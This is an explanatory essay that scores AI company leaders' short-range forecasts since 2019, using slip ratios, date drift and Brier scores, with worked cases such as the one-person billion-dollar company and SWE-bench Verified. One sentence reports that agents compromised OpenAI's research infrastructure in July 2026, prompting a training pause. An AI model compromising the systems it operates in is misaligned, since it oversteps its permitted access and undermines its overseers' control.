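# How Near-Term Predictions by AI Company Leaders Have Turned Out Since 2019

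## Who makes these claims and what pattern they are tested against

The leaders of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems often publicly predict what those systems will soon be able to do, and by when. In March 2025, Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) that he thought AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Six months later, people were still writing most of the world's code. In October 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said it was plausible that his company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. In early September 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI had met the goal.

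Leaders of the same companies have made many such claims since 2019. Enough of the deadlines have passed to compare the leaders' record with that of other industries that repeatedly pushed back their promised dates.

### Whose statements count, and from when

A frontier AI executive is a chief executive, founder, chief scientist or other senior officer of a company that trains the most capable AI models, and who makes the claim while in that post. The six relevant companies are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, which Amodei and other OpenAI staff founded after leaving at the end of 2020; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Meta, the owner of Facebook; Microsoft; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded.

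Requiring speakers to hold a qualifying post when they make a claim ties the claim to their interests at the time. Amodei's statements count from his time as vice president of research at OpenAI and from his time at Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever's statements count from his time as OpenAI's chief scientist, but not after he left to start a much smaller company. Jensen Huang has strong views on the subject but is outside the group. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips on which most of these models run. Not everyone in the group predicts rapid progress. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that making current language models larger would not produce human-level AI.

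Before 2019, people who made predictions about language models had little outside money at stake and only very small systems to study. Both conditions changed around that year. OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, set up a company that could take investors' capital, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in the summer of 2019. In the same period, OpenAI researchers began to scale up large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and pick up many other skills in the process. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the models of 2019 could barely produce a coherent paragraph. But his group noticed that models got better at all kinds of tasks when given more computing power and data, and it forecast that they would keep improving. Training a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 at that time, while by 2025 the largest training runs were heading for billions.

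In 2025, Amodei also recalled predicting around 2019 that within five years such models would help people write code, talk like human beings and earn billions of dollars. All of that happened, but scoring the prediction fairly requires a record of what he said at the time.

Three terms recur in these claims. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human input. For example, it might open files, run a program, read the error message and try again. The benchmark CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of research papers using the code published with them. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, by CORE-Bench's makers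 Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, gives the best score in late 2024 as 38 percent. Because the tasks stay fixed, anyone can later check whether agents reached a predicted score. A prediction that agents will "transform work" is too vague to check in this way.

### The slip pattern

A builder announces that a new technology will arrive in a year or a few years. The date passes without it, and the builder announces a new date, about as far away as the first one was when it was announced.

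The slip pattern differs from ordinary lateness because the remaining wait stays about the same however much time passes. A power station due in 2020 that opens in 2022 is two years late, but it does open. The slip pattern can be measured as date drift, the number of years a speaker's predicted date moves for each calendar year that passes. If someone says in 2020 that a machine will be ready in 2022, and says in 2023 that it will be ready in 2025, the predicted date has moved three years in three years. The drift is 1, and the predicted wait is still two years. With a drift of 0.5, the wait would shrink by six months each year, so the forecasts would be poor but the machine would be getting nearer.

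The best-known cases involve self-driving cars. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI for fifty years, keeps a yearly tally of predictions, including his own. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) revisits twenty forecasts about such cars that circulated in 2017, most of them from company executives. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and Brooks counted none of them as fulfilled. He chose the forecasts to show how strong the hype was, so they are weak evidence of how often executives in general are wrong, but they do show that a whole industry can be wrong in the same direction at once.

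Brooks also describes how a missed date is easier to overlook when the meaning of the prediction changes. In 2017, "self-driving car" meant a car that would take its owner anywhere without human help. By 2025, it mostly meant a taxi service in certain cities, with remote staff to help cars that get stuck. A company can meet an old promise in this new sense only, so its score depends on which meaning the judge uses.

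In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that predicted dates slip so regularly because people who see rapid progress in the laboratory expect the rest of the world to move at that pace. A research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and then a gold rush often follows, with a major improvement every six months or so. But he estimates that adoption typically takes twenty years or more, even for software, and that reshaping an economy takes over fifty. When a reader objected that these cycles are getting shorter, Brooks answered that people in all his earlier examples had thought so too.

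Some recent evidence fits poorly with his figure for software. At the start of 2026, the typical OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). But OpenAI was using its own product, and few other employers are as well placed to adopt coding agents. Still, if Brooks is right about the mechanism, claims about what a model can do should come true closer to the predicted dates than claims about how many people will use it.

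### Why AI leaders might promise too much

AI companies need money well before their products can earn it back. Investors pay for expected future earnings, so predicting that a valuable ability will arrive early raises the value of a company's shares today. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion. Anthropic's *Announcements* list the launch of its most capable models on 9 November 2026 and the start of the roadshow for its share sale the following day. A roadshow is the series of meetings where a company presents itself to investors. This timing is normal commercial practice and does not prove exaggeration, but it means that the people judging the company's technical promises were about to decide whether to buy its shares.

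Recruiting and sales also encourage bold predictions. A researcher choosing between laboratories has a reason to prefer the one that expects to be first, and a business customer may sign a contract partly for what next year's model will do. Newspapers can build a headline on a bold date, but hardly ever on a careful one.

Some academics have directly accused AI companies of making claims that serve their commercial interests. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt told Barfield that the companies had made big investments which "have to pay off". He thought that even their warnings served this end, because a firm that presents its technology as too dangerous for others to handle makes the public dependent on it. Narayanan and colleagues, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote in late 2024 that insiders had a commercial incentive to say certain things and a track record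 of saying them. They gave the example of Sutskever, who promoted scaling at OpenAI, which needed to raise money for ever larger models, and then said the age of scaling was over when he was at a new company with far less capital than its rivals. The timing suggests that commercial interest influenced him, but the press had also just reported that three leading developers were having trouble with their next models, which might have changed a disinterested person's mind too.

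Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to Barfield that people who think present techniques are very powerful are more likely to work at the companies that use them. Those companies would then be full of optimists, and their leaders would give early dates because they believed them rather than as salesmanship.

*The AI expectations gap*, a survey by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), fits this account. It found that 91 percent of Anthropic staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 percent of American adults. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, against 5 percent of American workers. So the expectation of fast progress is widespread in the company, not something its chief executive invented for investors. The survey does not show why the staff believe it. They may have joined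 because they were optimists, or learned something from the systems they work with, and many of them presumably own shares.

The distinction matters for scoring because a sincere optimist whose predictions keep failing should start giving later dates, while someone who uses the dates to raise money has reason to keep predicting near ones.

The companies reject the charge of marketing. When the presider at the Council on Foreign Relations told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's talk of its mission "all marketing", he cited two decisions that had cost the company money. Anthropic had funded research into the inner workings of models when it had no commercial value, and it had held back its first model for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT created the market. In 2025, when Huang made an accusation much like Kersting's, Amodei called it an "outrageous lie", a phrase quoted in the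 headline of *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025). These replies are decent evidence that Amodei means what he says but weak evidence that his dates are right, since people can make real sacrifices for a mistaken forecast.

Some critics of the companies also think the argument from incentives proves less than the people making it suppose. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's parliament that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but that concerns about AI and human extinction go back decades, to before OpenAI or Anthropic existed (recorded by openparliament.ca). If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders* concedes that fundraising motives matter a little in deciding how far to trust a chief executive, but treats the truth of the claims as a separate question. Both were discussing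 danger, but the same reasoning applies to predicted dates, because a motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a forecast and doesn't settle whether it is right.

### Why they might know better than outsiders

Insiders work with models the public has not seen, and they have measurements of how those models perform on real work. OpenAI's September post, which Fortune (2026) called unusually granular, shows the kind of evidence a leader can draw on, such as how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths and how often a researcher has to step in. In over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone stepped in at least once. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Few outsiders could have known either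 figure at the time.

Leaders also set targets, which are dates for their own company's work. The research intern was a target, and OpenAI could assign people and computers to meeting it. Anthropic had no such control over the share of code that AI writes in other companies. Even a company's control over its own work is limited. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks.

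Insiders also argue from trends. In a mid-2025 interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Amodei said that people misjudge exponential growth: if something doubles every six months, then two years before it arrives it looks only one-sixteenth finished. The arithmetic is right, since two years hold four doublings and 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. In general, if an ability must still grow by a factor *F* and doubles every *d* months, the wait is

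*d* × log₂ *F* months.

Under this formula, an error in the doubling time can shift the forecast more than an error in the distance to the goal. If the goal is twice as far off as the forecaster thought, reaching it takes one more doubling, or six months. But if the doubling time is nine months rather than six, the same four doublings take three years instead of two. An insider with good data on the rate of improvement therefore has a real advantage, provided that the data measure what was promised and the trend holds.

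Narayanan and colleagues put insiders' advantage at a few months at most, because several companies stay close to the leading edge and some publish their models. They considered this minor for a three-year forecast, and three months is a small part of thirty-six. But three months is half the time covered by a claim with a six-month deadline, so their estimate, if correct, is a reason to expect insiders to do well on the shortest claims. The evidence Narayanan and colleagues gave for a poor track record came mainly from self-driving cars, where different people made the promises. They suggested that someone systematically check what prominent insiders had predicted about AI over the previous ten years.

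Company insiders can have weaker evidence for their claims than their access suggests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had based one judgement about a model's ability to automate research mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of the tests had become too easy for the model. People are also unreliable judges of how much AI helps them. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered earlier findings that workers had perceived a larger gain than researchers measured.

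### What the near dates can reveal about the far ones

The claims with the most at stake have not come due. In the same talk in which he gave the 90 percent figure, Amodei said that in two, three or perhaps four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields and do any job that a person can do remotely, and he put his confidence at 70 or 80 percent. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Governments, investors and students choosing a career have to decide how seriously to take such statements before the dates arrive. Until then, short-range claims whose deadlines have passed are the only part of the insiders' forecasting that anyone can check. (A short-range claim here is a statement that something checkable will happen within five years; most of those now due had under two.)

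Skill at near-term prediction need not carry over to long-term prediction, or vice versa. A leader who has seen the next model in testing can predict its benchmark scores with some confidence, but that knowledge is of little use for predicting 2035. A leader may also be wrong about the next six months because customers adopt a tool too slowly, and still be right about how the underlying technology improves over the longer term.

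Amodei could be right about the broad trend in AI even if he missed most of his short deadlines. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected over the previous three years, give or take a year or two, though he might not have foreseen the specific direction that coding took. An error of a year or two is small in a ten-year forecast, but it is longer than the time he allowed in March 2025 for AI to write 90 percent of code.

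## Turning a remark into a forecast that can be scored

At Anthropic's first developer conference, in May 2025, Mike Krieger, then the company's chief product officer, asked Amodei on stage when the first billion-dollar company with one human employee would appear. Amodei answered "2026". Krieger said he absolutely bought that, and they moved on to advice for developers. The exchange lasted a few seconds, according to Sozai's *Code with Claude Opening Keynote*, an automatic transcript of the event.

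The answer makes a good practice case because it names a year, concerns the world outside Anthropic and falls due on 31 December 2026. But nobody can score it as it stands. "Billion-dollar" could describe a company's price or its yearly sales, and "one human employee" may or may not include the founder. Six steps turn a remark like this into something a stranger could judge:

1. Find the original recording or text.
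2. Copy the exact words, with every "may", "probably" and "I would guess".
3. Write down the date of the statement, the deadline, the quantity, the population it covers and who will measure it.
4. Write a strict reading and a charitable one.
5. Decide whether the remark is a forecast or a target.
6. Look up what happened.

Looking up the outcome comes last because someone who already knows it can nearly always find a reading to fit.

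### Getting the words right

Second-hand accounts can easily misreport a short remark. Amodei returned to his prediction at the following year's conference, in May 2026. daax-dev's *A Conversation with Dario Amodei & Daniela Amodei* (2026), a page of notes on the talk, quotes him as saying that there had been two-person companies "that are $1 billion" and one person worth several hundred million. The summary on the same page instead describes two-person companies worth hundreds of millions. Someone who read only the summary would think he had reported much less progress than he did.

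An unverified probability can distort a forecast's score. In a note added to *A Conversation with Dario and Daniela Amodei*, the blogger 宝玉 says that when Krieger asked Amodei in 2025 about a billion-dollar company with one person, Amodei put the chance at 70 to 80 percent. xhack-net's *Dario's '$1B with one person' vision now has a real-world match* repeats the figure. But the transcript of the 2025 conversation contains no probability, so the figure is hearsay unless a recording turns up. Amodei may have given it in another interview around the same time. Or someone may have taken it from his remarks at the Council on Foreign Relations two months earlier, where he gave "70 or 80 percent" for a much larger claim about AI matching Nobel Prize winners.

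Retellings can also get a remark's date wrong. Altman made a similar prediction before Amodei, in an interview with Alexis Ohanian, the co-founder of Reddit. He said that he and other technology chief executives had a betting pool on the first year with a one-person billion-dollar company, which "now will happen". *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?* (Confino, 2024), published in February 2024, places the interview at a September conference, so Altman said it in 2023 at the latest. Yet PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here* dates the remark to early 2024, presumably because the press picked it up then. The mistake is harmless here because Altman named no year, but for a claim with a six-month deadline, a four-month error would amount to most of the lead time (the time from the claim to its deadline).

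Press coverage also adds and removes hedges. Benzinga's *Jeff Bezos-Backed Anthropic's CEO Says The First Billion Dollar Company* (2025) has "Will Appear Next Year" in its headline but "as early as 2026" in its first sentence. Fast Company Middle East softened this further, to a company that "could emerge as soon as 2026". If the first such company appears in 2028, or never, the headline is wrong but the softest version is still true. The headline is closest to Amodei's original remark, which had no hedge.

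More often, scorers drop the hedge. In January 2025, Altman wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard from AI Forecast Ledger, lists this as "AI agents join the workforce in 2025" and marks it as missed. Taken literally, a sentence with "may" in it can hardly turn out false. A judge can still hold the speaker to it, because most listeners will have heard a prediction, but the record should include the word so that readers can decide how much allowance to make for it.

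### Filling in the blanks

Amodei's one-word answer leaves most of the details open. The deadline is the easiest to settle, since "2026" naturally covers the whole year and Eastern Eye reported in May 2026 that he still expected the company before the end of the year. The forecast covers every company in the world. The result is hard to measure because nobody has the job of measuring it, and the public usually learns what a private company is worth only when investors buy shares in it or another firm buys all of it. A founder could own a billion-dollar business in December 2026 without the public finding out until a sale in 2027.

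When a speaker gives no clear deadline, some judges make one up. In 2016, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person under a second "either now or in the near future". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) gives him until 2021 and marks him wrong. In 2001, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed that a self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The archive sets his deadline at 2010. No such takeoff had happened by 2020, so he was wrong by either date, but measuring from 2010 would overstate how far off he was.

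The population being measured can also change between the claim and the grading. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) judges Amodei's claim that AI would write 90 percent of code partly against estimates of 25 to 30 percent at major companies, but people dispute whose code he meant.

Writing both a strict and a charitable reading of a remark makes such disagreements visible. The strict reading is the plain public meaning. For the one-person company, it might be that by 31 December 2026 there is a company where exactly one person works, founder included, and that investors, a buyer or the stock market have valued it at $1 billion or more. The charitable reading is the meaning most favourable to the speaker that the words and their context allow. Krieger asked about an "employee", and a founder who owns the firm is arguably not one, so a founder with a single hire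 might qualify. Outside contractors would not count as employees. A "billion-dollar company" might be one with a billion dollars in yearly sales.

Amodei has since made part of the charitable reading hard to defend. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Code with Claude Announces Managed Agents, Proactive Workflows, Capability Curve* (2026) reports that he repeated the prediction in May 2026 and noted that two-person companies built with AI had already passed a billion dollars in valuation. He presented these companies as progress towards the prediction, but if a founder and one hire had been enough, he could have said that it had come true.

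The last check is whether the speaker was forecasting or setting a target. Amodei was forecasting, since Anthropic was not trying to build the one-person company. Archives of failed predictions often mix the two. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg said that "one of our goals" for the next five to ten years was to surpass people at seeing, hearing, language and general cognition, and the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists this as a falsified prediction. Keenable includes a goal of a billion AI agents that Marc Benioff set as head of the software company Salesforce, but acknowledges that it was a corporate goal. A missed target is still worth recording, but it may reflect a change of plan or a shortage of staff as much as a mistaken view of the technology. Companies also deliberately set some targets high to motivate their employees.

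### Has anyone built the one-person company?

The most publicized candidate is Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online. Matthew Gallagher started it from his house in Los Angeles with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools, which wrote the software, produced the advertisements and answered customers. The New York Times checked the company's accounts and reported 2025 sales of $401 million and a profit of $65 million (republished in Malaysia by The Star as *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother)*, 2026). By April 2026, Medvi was on course for $1.8 billion in sales that year.

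Medvi fails the strict reading on two counts. Two people work there, because Gallagher has hired his brother, and the company has never raised outside money and has no official valuation. The often repeated "$1.8 billion" is projected sales. Medvi would be worth $1 billion at a little over fifteen times its 2025 profit. That multiple isn't far-fetched for a firm growing this fast, but no buyer has paid it. On the most charitable reading, which counts the brother as the one employee and uses sales as the measure, Medvi would qualify if its sales for the year pass $1 billion.

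The headcount also leaves out outside firms and contractors who do much of the work. CareValidate and OpenLoop Health provide Medvi with doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance, and handle customers' calls. Gallagher also uses two contract engineers, a law firm, an accounting firm and several media agencies. A competitor, Hims & Hers, had 2,442 employees and $2.4 billion in sales. The difference in headcount comes partly from AI and partly from how much work each firm outsources. Dan Sutera, a software entrepreneur, anticipated this problem two years earlier, when he told Confino he would "put an asterisk" next to a founder who got there with contractors.

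Some people still declared the prediction fulfilled. PYMNTS announced in its headline that the one-person company "Is Here", although the firm had two people. Altman told the New York Times by email that he appeared to have won his bet. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* instead urged readers to distrust AI miracles of this kind.

The other known candidates are much smaller or unnamed. *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Maor Shlomo built Base44, a tool for making software by chatting with an AI, and sold it to the website company Wix for $80 million within months of its launch. The price was less than a tenth of the required value, and Shlomo said he sold partly because he needed help to grow. Amodei did not name the two-person companies he mentioned, or the one-person company worth several hundred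 million. Highly profitable one-person firms also existed before today's AI. In 2008, the dating site Plenty of Fish made $10 million in profit with its founder as the only employee, according to Confino, though it had about 75 employees when it sold for $575 million in 2015.

A judge who knows the outcome can also be too harsh. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the techniques behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists". The AI Forecast Ledger marks him wrong because the number of American radiologists grew. But his five-year prediction was about who would read scans better, which the number of radiologists doesn't measure. That number is still somewhat relevant, because his advice to stop training radiologists implies that fewer would be needed.

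After these steps, a claim gets one of five verdicts: early, on time, late, not reached (the deadline has passed and the event has not happened) or open (the deadline has not yet passed). In early December 2026, the one-person company prediction is open on both readings. If no company qualifies by the end of the month, the verdict becomes "not reached", and it would change to "late" if one qualified afterwards.

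### Which claims get counted

Even if each claim is judged fairly, the overall record is unfair if the claims are a skewed selection. Suppose one executive makes 100 forecasts and 70 come true, while another makes 40 and 10 come true. Both have 30 failures, so an archive that collects only failures would show them as equals, although the first was right 70 percent of the time and the second 25 percent. Calculating a hit rate requires the number of forecasts that came true, which these archives leave out by design. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, for example, labels forecasts only as falsified or open.

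Choosing well-known predictions also skews the selection, even if no one intends it. Suppose a chief executive makes 90 cautious predictions, of which 72 come true, and 10 bold ones, of which 2 come true. Her overall success rate is 74 percent. Reporters cover all 10 bold predictions but only 5 of the cautious ones, 4 of them correct. The public record then shows 6 successes in 15 predictions, or 40 percent, even if every reporter quoted her accurately. A score based only on well-known claims therefore mostly reflects how bold claims turn out and is a poor guide to how often the speaker is right.

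Selection can also make leaders' predictions look more accurate than they were. Companies are more likely to announce targets they met than targets they missed, and people remember their correct predictions better than their wrong ones.

The existing scorecards differ a good deal in what they let in.

| Scorecard | What it includes | Claims settled | Came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2025 in AI predictions* | A convenience sample, mostly specific and near-term | 12 | 1, and 1 in part |
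| AI Forecast Ledger, 4 September 2026 | The "loudest" public forecasts | 5 of 11 | 1 |
| Keenable, 28 August 2026 | Missed deadlines only | 44 | None, by design |
| The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions | False or still open forecasts only | All marked false | None, by design |

The researcher Jessica Taylor writes the first of these every year. She graded twelve predictions about 2025 and judged ten false or probably false. Nine of the ten overestimated AI, and the tenth, her own, underestimated it. The only fully correct prediction came from Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of current AI, who had said that no single system would manage more than four tasks on an agreed list. Taylor concludes that the predictions mostly overestimated progress, but notes that people who expect AI to be impressive soon are more likely to make striking near-term predictions.

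The AI Forecast Ledger publishes a test for each forecast and links to dated evidence, so a reader who disagrees with a verdict can see the basis for it. It also has two AI models check its verdicts blind. One is Grok, made by Musk's company xAI, but the ledger still counts all three settled forecasts from frontier AI executives, by Musk, Amodei and Altman, as misses. The only forecast it counts as correct is Yudkowsky's bet that an AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

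These totals overlap heavily. Amodei's coding claim and Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 appear in Taylor's review, the ledger and Keenable's archive. They are the only two predictions by frontier AI executives among Taylor's twelve. Taylor's review and the ledger together contain verdicts on only three claims by executives. That is far too few to calculate a hit rate, and the sample is also skewed toward famous claims.

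Keenable's archive is larger, with 44 statements by 30 people since 1950, and Keenable reports that only two were too pessimistic. This may be strong evidence that forecasters lean towards optimism, but an archive of missed deadlines is bound to include more optimists, because sceptics who say that something is decades away seldom set a deadline that anyone checks. Keenable also counts each public statement separately, even where one overlaps with or revises another. Six of the 44 are Musk's, most of them about self-driving cars.

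A better method is to choose the pool of predictions before looking at any outcomes. The pool could be, for example, every dated claim by a fixed list of people in a fixed set of interviews and posts. A reader commenting on Taylor's review suggested a program that would gather every checkable prediction by about a hundred prominent AI commentators and grade them automatically. This would include the dull predictions that existing scorecards lack.

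### Measuring how late

"Late" covers both a week and a decade. The slip is the time by which an event came after its deadline, and the slip ratio compares the time an event really took with the time the speaker allowed for it:

slip ratio = (date of event − date of claim) ÷ (deadline − date of claim)

Suppose an executive says on 1 January 2023 that a household robot will be on sale within a year, and it goes on sale on 1 July 2024. It took eighteen months instead of the twelve she allowed, so the ratio of actual to allowed time is 1.5 and the slip is six months. A ratio of 1 means on time, and anything below 1 is early.

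The same slip produces a much higher ratio for a short promise than for a long one. A three-month promise fulfilled six months late has a ratio of 9 ÷ 3 = 3, while a ten-year promise fulfilled six months late has a ratio of 10.5 ÷ 10 = 1.05. It is therefore best to report the slip alongside the ratio.

If the robot is still not on sale on 1 January 2026, the exact ratio is still unknown, but it must be more than 3, because three years have passed and the executive allowed one. Statisticians call such a case censored. The same happens in medical trials when some patients are still alive at the end, and researchers know only the minimum time those patients survived.

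Overdue predictions have no final ratio of actual to predicted time, but leaving them out always flatters the speaker because they are the worst misses. Suppose a speaker makes five claims, each with a lead time of one year. Three of the events arrive, with ratios of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5, and two are still missing after three years. The average of the three that arrived is 1.1, which looks like a very good record. Counting the missing two at their lower bound of 3 raises the average to 1.86, and the true figure must be higher. The median, or middle value, avoids the problem in this example because it is 1.5 however late the missing two turn out to be.

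Claims that are not yet due create the opposite problem. Suppose a speaker makes ten predictions in January 2026, all due in January 2028, and two have come true by December 2026. Those two took less than half the predicted time, so their ratios are below 0.5. A judge who counted them now and ignored the other eight would make the speaker look very good at forecasting. It is safer to score all ten together once they are due.

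Date drift applies to people who predict the same event more than once, and it needs no deadline to have passed:

date drift = (new predicted date − old predicted date) ÷ (date of new statement − date of old statement)

If someone says in 2020 that a machine will be ready in 2026, and says in 2024 that it will be ready in 2028, the predicted date has moved two years later over four years, a drift of 0.5. A drift of 0 means the predicted date has not changed, and a negative drift means it has moved earlier.

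Drift and slip ratio are connected. If the drift keeps a steady value *D*, and the event arrives when the predicted date finally meets the calendar, then a first predicted wait of *W* years turns into a real wait of

*W* ÷ (1 − *D*) years,

and the slip ratio of the first prediction is 1 ÷ (1 − *D*). In the example, six years become twelve and the machine is ready in 2032. With a drift of 0.8, they become thirty. As the drift approaches 1, the wait grows without limit, which is the pattern Brooks found in self-driving cars.

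The measure works only if both statements describe the same event. A low drift does not prove good judgement, because someone who moves a date in response to new evidence has a higher drift than someone who repeats the old date until it proves wrong. Amodei's prediction of a one-person company has a drift of 0 so far, since he said 2026 in both May 2025 and May 2026.

### Scoring a stated probability

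When a speaker says how sure they are, a judge can go beyond right and wrong. The most common measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

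The logarithmic score measures surprise instead. It is −log₂ of the probability the speaker gave to what happened, measured in bits. If the speaker gave the event a 50 percent chance, the surprise is one bit, the same as for a coin landing heads. At 25 percent, it is two bits, the same as for two heads in a row.

If Amodei did put the chance of a one-person billion-dollar company at 70 to 80 percent, we can score the forecast at the midpoint, 75 percent. His Brier score would be (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 if such a company appears by the deadline and 0.75² = 0.5625 if it doesn't. The surprise would be 0.42 bits if it appears and 2 bits if it doesn't.

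| Stated probability | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if not | Surprise, if it happens | Surprise, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.51 bits | 1.74 bits |
| 75% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.42 bits | 2 bits |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 bits | Infinite |

The two scores differ most at the extremes. Someone who says 100 percent and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1, which later successes can average down, but an infinite logarithmic score, which keeps the average infinite however well they do later. The logarithmic score therefore suits public speakers poorly, because they often talk as if they were certain when they presumably aren't. The missing probability also matters, because a judge who took the bare answer "2026" as a claim of certainty would penalize Amodei far more for a miss than one who trusted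 the second-hand figure.

Both scores reward honesty. If a speaker privately believes the chance is *b* but announces *p*, the Brier score they should expect is

(*p* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

A forecaster's expected Brier score is the squared gap between the probability they announce and the one they believe, plus an amount that depends only on how uncertain they are. Lower scores are better, so forecasters do best by announcing what they believe. Someone who believes 75 percent and says so should expect a score of 0.1875, while someone who believes 75 percent but announces 100 should expect 0.25, even though the more confident claim makes a better headline.

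A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because even a good forecaster's 75 percent predictions should fail a quarter of the time. With many predictions, a judge can check whether about three in four of those made at 75 percent came true, and can compare the forecaster's average score with that of someone who answered the same questions. This comparison matters because questions differ in difficulty, and anyone can score close to 0 on easy ones, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

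Executives rarely give the numbers needed to score their forecasts. Taylor's review also collects nine predictions about later years by leaders of frontier AI companies, and only one of them includes a probability. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 50 percent chance of artificial general intelligence within three years. In the others, Zuckerberg "would guess", Amodei finds his date "quite likely", Altman says "probably" and Musk says "for sure". Outside forecasters routinely give percentages in surveys. When an executive does the same, an archive may misgrade the forecast. Keenable lists another of Legg's forecasts among its 44 misses, although he had stated it as a range of probabilities and the archive graded only the early end.

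## Benchmark scores and programming and mathematics contests

Predictions are easiest to judge when they include a test, a score and a date. Amodei made one like this in a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. It concerned SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark on which AI companies routinely reported their models' results at the time.

### Amodei's 90 percent

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a real problem that someone reported in one of twelve open-source software projects and that a programmer later fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. Tests that the model has not seen then check that the problem is gone and that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*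 (2026), three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from an older version of the benchmark, and the company kept 500 that seemed clear and fair.

Most of the tasks are small. Vals AI, a firm that runs its own tests of AI models, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that 455 of the 500 tasks are estimated to take less than an hour and only three more than four hours.

Amodei made his prediction twice in one conversation, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. About twenty minutes in, he said that Anthropic's latest model scored about 50 percent, up from a best score of 3 or 4 percent at the start of the year. "I think in another year we'll probably be at 90%," he said, adding that he didn't know and that it might take less. Two hours later, he guessed that models would reach "at least 90%" in another ten months.

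According to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, he then said "I would guess again, 2026, 2027 Twitter people who crop out these numbers", and asked them to go away. The remark is hard to punctuate, but he was probably addressing Twitter users in 2026 and 2027 who would quote him without his caveats. A more generous reading is that he was giving 2026 or 2027 as a new date for the 90 percent, which would make the prediction come true on time.

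Models missed both deadlines. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9 percent, about three quarters of the way from 50 to the predicted 90. The record was still just over 80 percent when Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had scored 93.9 percent, averaged over five runs. The company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 80.8 percent, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

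Counting from 11 November 2024, when the interview came out, the two versions of the claim score as follows.

| Version of the claim | Time allowed | Time taken | Slip | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Another year" | 365 days | 512 days | 147 days | 1.40 |
| "Another 10 months" | 304 days | 512 days | 208 days | 1.68 |

The verdict is "late" in both cases, by between five and seven months.

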